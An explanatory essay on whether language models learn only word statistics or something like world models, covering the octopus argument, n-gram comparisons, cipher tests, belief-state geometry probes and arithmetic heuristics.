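A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son seems to have learned which name follows which rather than how the two people are related. Some researchers think language models learn only patterns of this kind. In the strongest version of their view, training records only which pieces of text tend to occur together, and readers supply any knowledge they find in the output.

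Supporters of this view offer both an argument about what anyone could learn from text alone and evidence about how models behave. The argument and the evidence support different conclusions.

### Knowing a word by its company

The idea that word statistics carry something like meaning is older than neural language models. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that we know a word by the company it keeps, and later "distributional" theories of meaning took him literally. To compare words, a program counts which other words appear near each of them. Suppose it finds these counts in a small collection of texts:

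| | near "ate" | near "ripe" | near "tied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coconut | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| rope | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To measure how similar two rows are, researchers commonly multiply them entry by entry, add up the products and divide the total by the lengths of both rows. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For mango and coconut this gives 66 / (10 × 7), or 0.94. For coconut and rope it gives 0.29, and for mango and rope 0. The program has separated the fruit from the rope with no information about what a fruit is. Researchers compute rows like these from very large collections of text and compress them into static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

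A transformer takes much more context into account, but on this view it is still doing the same sort of thing.

### The argument from form

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. It defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent to get a window opened. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

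The argument is that communicative intents concern things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or imaginary worlds, while the training text contains only expressions. A learner that never sees the intents has no way to work out which intent goes with which expression. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

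The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it may notice that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when those words came up. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. When Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

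Today's chatbots handle such requests easily, which is evidence against the prediction that an emergency would expose a system trained on form. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers now train many models on images and on people's ratings of their answers as well as on text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or from signs of whether a conversation succeeded.

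Bender and Koller make a more awkward concession about computer code. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. Critics pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't obvious why the developer would have to do that, since a model trained to predict the text is already trained to predict the expected results in unit tests, and correct predictions lower its loss.

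*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that the system's text can't be based on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, the text seems coherent because people are used to finding intentions behind words.

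This reasoning is more convincing about intent than about the world. A system that has never shared a thought with anyone might still build an internal model of a chessboard if that helped it predict the written record of a game. We can't tell whether it has done so from a description of its training data; we need evidence about its internals. Bender and Koller conclude more cautiously that models like BERT, an early transformer, learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and they cite evidence that BERT contains information about grammatical structure. Their argument doesn't establish that models learn only word statistics.

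### How far counting words gets

If a model has learned only word statistics, we should be able to say which ones. The obvious candidates are the frequencies of n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same words in its training text. If "the tired dog" occurs 20 times and "slept" follows it 12 times, the model gives "slept" a probability of 12/20, or 0.6.

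The trouble is that most long runs never occur at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10³² possible runs of seven. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, therefore used rules that can keep a token of the context, drop it, or allow any token in its place. With invented counts, three such rules might give:

| Rule | Text it looks for | Times found | Followed by "slept" | Probability |
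|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every word | the tired dog | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Drop "tired" | the dog | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Allow any word for "tired" | the (any word) dog | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each of its predictions on new stories, he found the closest match among 378 rules that use up to seven tokens of context. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, the transformer's first choice was "play", though the story continued with "climb". A rule that matches any word at the start of a sentence followed by "loved to" also gave "play" as its first choice. The transformer and the closest rule had the same first choice 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

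These numbers are surprisingly high, but Nguyen chose the closest rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and one of the 378 rules will often fit. A fixed procedure that always used the longest run of up to seven tokens found in the training text agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time. The gap comes partly from the richer rules and partly from picking the best one each time, and the n-gram account doesn't explain how the transformer would choose a rule. Nguyen calls his rules a description, not an explanation. He also thinks leading models clearly go well beyond n-grams, since writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens against the training text.

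The order in which models learn is better evidence for the view. Chang and Bergen reported in 2022 that language models first predict words by how common they are, then roughly by which word tends to follow which, and only later make subtler predictions. The plateau in the invented biographies was a similar stage, when the model had learned the possible cities but not which person came from which city.

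Nguyen's transformer followed the same course with longer runs of words. Its predictions first grew closer to the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules with four tokens of context or fewer, while they continued to approach those with six or seven. A defender of the view can reply that the model is merely learning the statistics of longer runs, but most long runs have no counts to learn, so the model must have some way of treating a new run as similar to ones it has seen. The dispute is over how it does this, and whether that involves anything like a model of the subject matter.

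### Answers that depend on how likely they are as text

Tests of understanding have sometimes accidentally let models score well by using word statistics. BERT did very well on a test of argument comprehension. In 2019, Niven and Kao added an altered version of each question with one part negated, so that certain words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

A more systematic approach is to work out which mistakes a text predictor should make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with tasks that have only one right answer, so it shouldn't matter how common that answer is in text. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!".

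Their prediction rests on Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to the probability of the message given the answer, multiplied by the probability of the answer on its own. A perfect decoder gives the message zero probability under every wrong answer, so it makes no difference how common each answer is. An imperfect decoder might give the message a probability of 0.9 under the right answer and 0.05 under a similar-looking wrong one, which favours the right answer by 18 to 1. If the wrong answer is 50 times as common in ordinary text, the odds become 18 to 50 and the wrong answer becomes more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they carried out this calculation.

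One test of GPT-4 used 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words made the sentences less likely ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and shuffling the result made them less likely still ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). Given the sentences in code, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely ones correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes often sounded more natural than the correct answers. For example, it decoded a sentence beginning "Sorry, Annathon writes" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes". When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

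Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while other shifts are rare. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

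These results show that training a model to predict text affects its performance even on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They are weaker evidence that the model has learned only word statistics. The shuffled sentences almost certainly appear nowhere in the training text, so a model that decodes even 13% of them perfectly must be combining smaller pieces, perhaps the coded forms of single words or letters. A system with an excellent model of the world would also lean towards likely answers when unsure, as people do when they read bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for these models, not that the models can't do them.

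### Whether this still holds for newer models

The effect shrank once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this type. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, sorting a list into alphabetical order was easier for o1-preview than sorting it into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i".

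*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar gap for GPT-4o, a model without this training. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at best 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right.

Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The effect may well persist in them on hard enough tasks, since it appeared in o1-preview mainly where the model still made mistakes. But any model that can write and run a program can avoid the problem on ciphers by doing so, a remedy McCoy and colleagues suggest.

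Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a related view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he proposes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the reasoning they write out mainly makes a good answer more likely to come next, whether or not that reasoning makes sense. In support, his group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct written reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't make the model worse at a formal reasoning task.

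That is good evidence that the written steps need not describe how a model gets its answer, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some related negative findings, from researchers at Apple, as the product of a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative results from smaller models might not apply to the newest ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. Kambhampati accepts the result and keeps his hypothesis. But no text contained the solution, so the retrieval would have to be approximate enough to build a new proof out of old parts. Retrieval of that kind is hard to distinguish from reasoning by looking at the output.

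### Replies to the argument from form

Bender and Koller's argument concerns reference, the link between words and things, and recognizing this resolves much of the disagreement with them. Suppose A and B often mention how long it takes to walk between the hut, the spring and the beach. The octopus could combine these times into a map and use it to predict what they will say about a route neither has mentioned before. It still couldn't pick out a beach if it saw one, so by Bender and Koller's definition it wouldn't know what "beach" means. But it would have a world model in the sense used here, a structure that matches the island and that it uses to make predictions.

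Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that there is more to meaning than reference. On the theory they favour, much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "widow" knows how it connects to marriage and death, and this knowledge doesn't depend on being able to recognise a widow by sight. If a model's internal states relate to one another in similar ways, the model has captured part of the meaning. They conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has done this from its design, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate.

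Bender and Koller can answer this with an older example from Harnad, that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, however carefully it related the words to one another. Experiments can investigate whether a model has learned such relations, but they won't decide the philosophical question of whether the relations count as meaning without any link to the world.

Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith (2021) studied mathematically how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions. An assertion is a piece of text that indicates that two expressions have the same value, such as a line of code stating that x equals 4. Their idealised learner can check, without limit, whether any two expressions are equal in any context, and it always gets a correct answer. It must give two expressions the same internal label exactly when they mean the same.

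If no expression's value changes with context, the learner can succeed by going through all possible expressions in a fixed order and labeling each one with the first expression that has the same value. "2 + 2", "3 + 1" and "4" might then all get the label "4", although the learner has no information about what four objects look like. If values can change with context, as those of variables and words like "she" do, then for some languages no program can always find the right labels.

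Merrill and colleagues take this as a sign that language models have fundamental limits. But the proof is about perfect success in the worst case, and a language model can lower its loss without always being right. The positive result is equally idealised, because real text contains a limited number of assertions and some of them are false. Still, the result shows that relations of meaning can be recovered from form alone in favourable conditions, even if reference can't.

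### What researchers should find if the view is right

If the strong view is right and a model contains only word statistics, a probe trained to predict a city's location should do no better on the model's activity than on static word embeddings, which are built only from those statistics. Changing the activity that the probe reads might replace one city's name with another, but it shouldn't change the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring countries in a consistent way, as moving the city on a map would.

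The view also implies that a model decodes a shift cipher using separate associations for particular coded words and letters, so it should have no shared mechanism that applies the same shift to any text. Voita and colleagues (2023) found neurons that respond to particular short phrases, but this is weak evidence for the view, because a model that also had a richer understanding would still need to recognise phrases.

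If these predictions fail, the strong view is wrong, but Bender and Koller's narrower claim might still be true. A model could have an accurate map of the island and use it in every prediction, yet still be unable to tell which object in front of it was the coconut.

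## The view that good prediction requires a model of what produced the text

The octopus could predict what A and B would say about a new route only if it had built a map from their remarks. Supporters of a second view think something similar happens throughout a language model. Some process in the world produced the training text, and a predictor that captures that process should be more accurate than one that captures only the wording.

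Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, gave a well-known statement of this view in a March 2023 interview. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether a system trained to imitate people could surpass them, and Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it. "It's not statistics," he said. "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" He argued that to compress the statistics, a model has to work out what in the world creates them. Since people write the text, he thought a good enough predictor could deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

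### Prediction as compression

Predicting text better is equivalent to compressing it better. A program can use a model's predictions to store text by giving a token of probability p a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 0.5 then takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6. This code length is the training loss, with the logarithm in base 2 instead of base e, so lowering the loss shortens the code.

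A source might repeat a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Zeros and ones are equally common overall, so a program that uses only their frequencies needs 1 bit per symbol. A program that also uses how often each symbol follows the other needs 0.92 bits, because a symbol differs from the one before it two times in three. A program that tracks the cycle and its current place in it needs no bits for the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 and 1 bit for the random symbol, which averages 0.33 bits per symbol. No code can be shorter on average, so the best compression of this source requires a model of how it works.

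The island works the same way. If it has 100 places, a list of the walking times between them contains 4,950 numbers. A map needs only 200, two coordinates for each place. If the ground is flat and the pace is steady, someone could calculate every walking time on the list from the map.

However, the loss counts only the bits needed to store the text once the model is available, not the bits needed to store the model itself, so a large enough network could keep the whole list without increasing the loss. The map has the advantage because the network's capacity is limited and new text keeps including routes that aren't on the list. How strongly training favours structure therefore depends on the network and the data as well as the objective.

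### Why the last improvements may come from rare skills

The argument is about predicting *well*, so it matters how far training gets. As developers add weights, data or computing power, the average loss falls along a predictable curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes it as a power law that holds over many orders of magnitude:

loss = floor + constant / size^α

The floor is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Researchers haven't settled why the curve has this shape.

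Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces called quanta. In their model, a network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies fall off as a power law. The smooth scaling curve would then be the sum of many small steps.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and lacking any skill adds the same amount to the loss each time that skill is needed. Once a network has learned the n most common skills, its loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, the loss above the floor falls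 as a power law in the number of weights, with exponent α.

Extra text reduces the loss more slowly than extra weights do. A network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and rarer skills appear in fewer examples. The number of learnable skills therefore grows only as the amount of text to the power 1/(1+α), which gives the loss an exponent of α/(1+α). If α were 1, halving the loss above the floor would take twice as many weights or four times as much text. Measured exponents are well below 1, so in practice halving it takes far larger increases.

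If this is right, a model learns common words and ordinary grammar early, and these account for most of the fall in loss. What it still has to learn might include the result of an unusual sum, or what a character will do when she doesn't know that someone has moved her keys. Few tokens depend on these, so learning them barely changes the average loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Michaud and colleagues also sorted a language model's predictions into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law with the expected exponent.

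None of this establishes what the skills are. A quantum could be a map of an island, a single fact or a rule about word endings, so the quantization model is equally consistent with the view that models learn many local rules. Other explanations also lead to scaling curves of this kind. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes networks as learning quanta gradually and in parallel, not one after another. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measurable properties of text, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. Although the steady fall in loss is evidence that there is always more to learn, it is weak evidence that what models learn late is a model of the world.

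### Belief states

Sutskever's claim is too loose to test as it stands. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of it precise using computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The paper treats the source of the text as a hidden Markov process, which is in one of several states at each step. The process emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

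The cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit is a process of this kind, called Zero-One-Random. Its three hidden states are "0 is due", "1 is due" and "a random bit is due". Someone who knows these rules perfectly still has to work out where the process is in the cycle. The best they can do is keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues emphasise that this makes prediction harder than generation, because the predictor has to infer which state the source is in.

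When a token arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state. For each hidden state, the observer multiplies its current probability by the probability that the process, from that state, would emit this token and move to a given next state. Adding up the results for each next state and dividing by the grand total gives probabilities that sum to 1. If η is the current belief and T(x) is the table of emit-and-move probabilities for token x, the rule is:

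new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Suppose the observer starts with equal thirds and the first token is 1. The process can't have been in the state "0 is due". From "1 is due" it would certainly have emitted a 1, which contributes 1/3 to the state that follows, "a random bit is due". From "a random bit is due" it would have emitted a 1 half the time, which contributes 1/6 to "0 is due". Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows:

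| Tokens so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | A random bit is due | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the chance of a 0 is one half, but for different reasons. After "10" the observer doesn't know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, whereas after "01" the observer knows that the random token does. If a 0 follows in both cases, "100" must continue with 1 and "010" must continue with 0. A predictor that had merged the two situations because their next-token odds were equal would have no basis for predicting these different continuations. Training on the next token alone might therefore lead a network to keep information about the whole future.

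For a recurrent network, which carries forward a single summary of the past, this is a theorem about perfect prediction. It doesn't automatically hold for a transformer, because attention can go back to earlier tokens and recover what the network needs later. Shai and colleagues therefore offer it as a hypothesis about transformers. Training can still favour preparing information in advance, because it also sends corrections from later predictions back to earlier positions.

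Zero-One-Random is too simple to test the hypothesis. Any three tokens in a row are enough to identify the position in the cycle, so a table with six entries predicts the process as well as possible, and an n-gram model would pass. A proper test needs a process for which no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough.

### A fractal in the residual stream

One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where a corner means certainty about one hidden state and the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new token maps the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region of itself. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller versions of itself. The theory therefore predicts a specific, intricate pattern before anyone looks inside a network.

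Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the belief state that the update rule gives for each input. Under this map, the activity in the last layer formed the predicted fractal.

A linear map from 64 numbers might produce almost any picture, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but paired each point with the wrong input. The fitted map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle, the best guess when the activity carries no information about the target. The pattern also sharpened gradually as training continued and the loss fell.

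A network that represented only its next prediction would show the same fractal on Mess3, because the process's next-token probabilities determine its belief states. To distinguish such a network from one that represents the belief states themselves, Shai and colleagues used a process called Random-Random-XOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token.

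They measured the distances between the network's representations of each pair of belief states, then compared them with the distances between the true belief states and with the distances between the next-token predictions. R-squared measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers another set accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. It was 0.95 for the belief states and 0.31 for the next-token predictions. The comparison somewhat favours belief states, since the network's distances come from a map fitted to them. But the map could hardly have recovered distinctions that the network had discarded, so the network evidently represented situations differently even when they had the same next-token predictions.

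The belief states of this second process appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. The last layer no longer represented them well, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next-token probabilities.

Shai and colleagues ran probing experiments and did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Perfect prediction also does not require the linear layout that gradient descent happened to find. They cite a transformer whose weights Goldstein set by hand, which solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

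*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes a similar point with networks trained normally. The training data were random grid walks that had to end on a given square after exactly 20 steps. Position and time are enough to predict everything that follows, but predicting only the next step takes less information. Transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and after the first attention block their residual stream contained the position divided by the number of steps so far. Later layers turned this into odds for the next step.

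Recurrent networks reached the same loss without forming a separate stage of this kind. The stage may form easily in transformers because attention computes averages, and the position divided by the number of steps is the average of the moves so far. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even if only one contains a map that is easy to read.

### From toy processes towards real text

Follow-up studies in 2026 tested larger models and more natural text, and their evidence gets weaker the closer they come to ordinary language.

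In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available, already trained language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They prompted each with 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes, in strings like "F Q V F Q". The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could recover the belief state from the residual stream, with an R-squared between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes, the residual stream contained clearly more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities contained.

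Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the residual stream with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, and inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. This goes beyond the 2024 work, but it doesn't quite prove that the models use their beliefs about the more distant future. Every belief state also fixes the odds for the next token, and the part that does so might alone explain the change in the output.

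Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as accurately as an ideal observer who remembers just the last three to five letters. For most of the processes and models, the researchers could extract better predictions from intermediate layers than the models gave. So a network can contain a good estimate of the hidden state without making full use of it.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in readable English. A teacher model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the program kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new student model with 110 million weights on the text alone. Because he controlled the steering, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the active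 direction at every token.

A probe on the student recovered this belief with an R-squared of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. He also trained a control student on text in which the steering jumped to any of the other seven directions at random, and its R-squared on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising how each direction affects the wording, and only the remaining 0.08 plausibly reflects knowledge of how the variable moves.

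Better evidence for that knowledge comes from how the student arranges the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the student's activity for each direction and looked for a plane in which the averages lie on a circle. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points on a ring, the true order fitted best, while in the control students it ranked somewhere in the middle. He used only the text before the first switch in each document, because after a switch, activity left over from the previous direction, which is always a neighbouring one, could have produced a ring by itself.

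In ordinary text, nobody knows what the hidden states are, so there is no correct belief to compare with the model's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) instead searched Gemma-2-9B for the shapes that beliefs would form. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The search looked for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron, and 13 groups were selected for testing. If a point in one of these shapes really represents a mixture of possibilities, its coordinates should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

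Only one of the five also stood out in a steering test, and it seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. It passed the prediction test near the corners of the triangle but failed in the middle. This makes it harder to read as a belief, because a simple label would do just as well at the corners, and the model would be unsure in the middle. Levinson's findings are preliminary, as he says himself.

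### Learning causes from text

Some critics doubt that a model can learn the causes behind a text by learning to predict it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict can learn only associations. He distinguishes associations from what would happen if someone intervened and what would have happened had things been different. Data about associations generally can't settle questions about the other two. For example, two quantities may rise together even if changing one would not change the other.

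Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that text contains more than associations, because people also write about what they did and what happened as a result, as when Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. A network trained only on text about experiments may therefore still learn what they reveal.

The test used 59,049 artificial systems, each with four variables. Every variable was the sum of a constant, some random noise and the earlier variables, each multiplied by −1, 0 or 1. The training text, in a simple made-up language, contained two kinds of string. Data strings gave the values of the variables, with at most two of them set by hand. Inference strings gave the answers to counterfactual questions.

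Suppose that in one system V2 equals V1 plus noise, and someone observes that V1 is 2 and V2 is 2.1. The noise was therefore 0.1. If V1 had been −1 and the noise had been the same, V2 would have been −0.9. Working this out requires knowing how the system works as well as what happened this time.

For 1,000 of the systems, the training set contained only data strings. The network's answers to counterfactual questions about these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The network could not have memorised the answers, so it must have worked out each system from the data and applied a method of inference learned on the others.

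Linear probes recovered some information about the systems from inside the network. Each system has ten numbers to recover, each −1, 0 or 1. The probes recovered one of them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the other nine was only 50% to 77% even at the best layer, where guessing would give 33%. The network's nearly perfect answers must therefore depend partly on information that these probes missed. In one worked example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte changed the network's internal activity so that the probe read a link between two variables as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those the altered system would give.

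This is strong evidence that a prediction objective can produce causal reasoning. It is not evidence that causal reasoning comes from observation alone, because the text labeled every intervention and included worked counterfactuals for 58,049 systems. *CausalNTP* (2026) studied a less helpful setting, in which the training samples listed some of a system's variables, either in causal order or out of it. With ordinary next-token training, neither order was enough to produce a predictor that relied on the true causes, and predictions got worse when the variables came in a different order than in training. Fixing this required changing the training objective.

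### The ideal predictor and the real one

The mathematics of belief states describes a perfect predictor, which real networks are not. An approximation that uses only recent tokens can come close to the best possible loss, and training puts little pressure on the network to replace it if the remaining gain is small. Networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits have predicted well without learning a coherent map or a correct law of motion. Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He could consistently say that they don't yet predict well enough, but the argument would then be about a hypothetical predictor rather than any existing model.

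Shai and colleagues point out that a complete belief state for natural language would need far more numbers than a residual stream has. If a text depends on ten hidden variables with five possible values each, a complete belief state has to cover about 9.8 million combinations. A network could save space by keeping a separate belief about each variable. That takes only 40 numbers, four per variable, because the fifth probability can be calculated from the other four. Jerpelea reports that Shai and colleagues found in 2026 that small transformers do this when several hidden processes generate the text together. The method is exact only when learning about one variable gives no information about the others, which can't often be true of people, places and events in a story.

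More basically, nobody knows the process behind human writing. Any collection of token sequences could have come from some hidden Markov process if the process can have infinitely many states. The claim that a model tracks the belief state of English therefore yields no predictions until someone specifies the states. Infinitely many processes would also produce any given text with the same probabilities, and no amount of training on the text can distinguish them. Shai and colleagues expect networks to settle on the smallest of these processes, which keeps only the distinctions that affect future tokens and so may leave out much of how the text came about.

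A text comes directly from a writer, and only indirectly from what the writer describes. A model of what writers will write has to resemble a model of the world when they report the world accurately. Where their reports are wrong, the two models differ, and the best predictor gives the writers' common errors a higher probability than the right answers, even if it also contains those answers.

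## The view that models learn many local rules, tested on arithmetic

Gradient descent immediately strengthens a rule that works for some of the current examples, even if that rule could never become a general method. Other rules then develop to cover other cases. Once the rules together predict most of the training text correctly, little error remains, so the corrections that might have merged them into one method shrink towards zero.

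On the third view, a language model's knowledge is a large collection of such rules, or heuristics. These rules can do more than record which words occur together. For example, one might compute whether an answer must lie between 150 and 180. But the rules need not fit together into a model of the subject.

Arithmetic is a good test because the right method is known. Someone who adds column by column and carries can add numbers of any length, whereas a collection of partial rules should fail on some problems.

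### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models trained on ordinary text: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models received no extra training in arithmetic, and each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat every number up to some limit as a single token, so they must produce the whole answer in one prediction rather than digit by digit.

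The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve, and about 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to keep performance high.

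Plotting each neuron's activity against the two numbers revealed many simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers is in a certain range or is even.

Several rules of this kind can together pick out 158, though no single one can. In the example below, the rule for 150 to 180 is real and the other two are invented. Each rule adds 5 to the score of every answer that fits it.

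| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 157 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 168 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 148 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 233 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax over the numbers from 0 to 1,000 gives 158 a probability of 0.89. Without the rule about the last digit, 158 would tie with every other number from 150 to 165, and its probability would drop to 0.06. Each rule is also easier to apply than subtraction, because the range rules need only the rough sizes of the two numbers and the last-digit rule needs only their last digits, 6 and 8.

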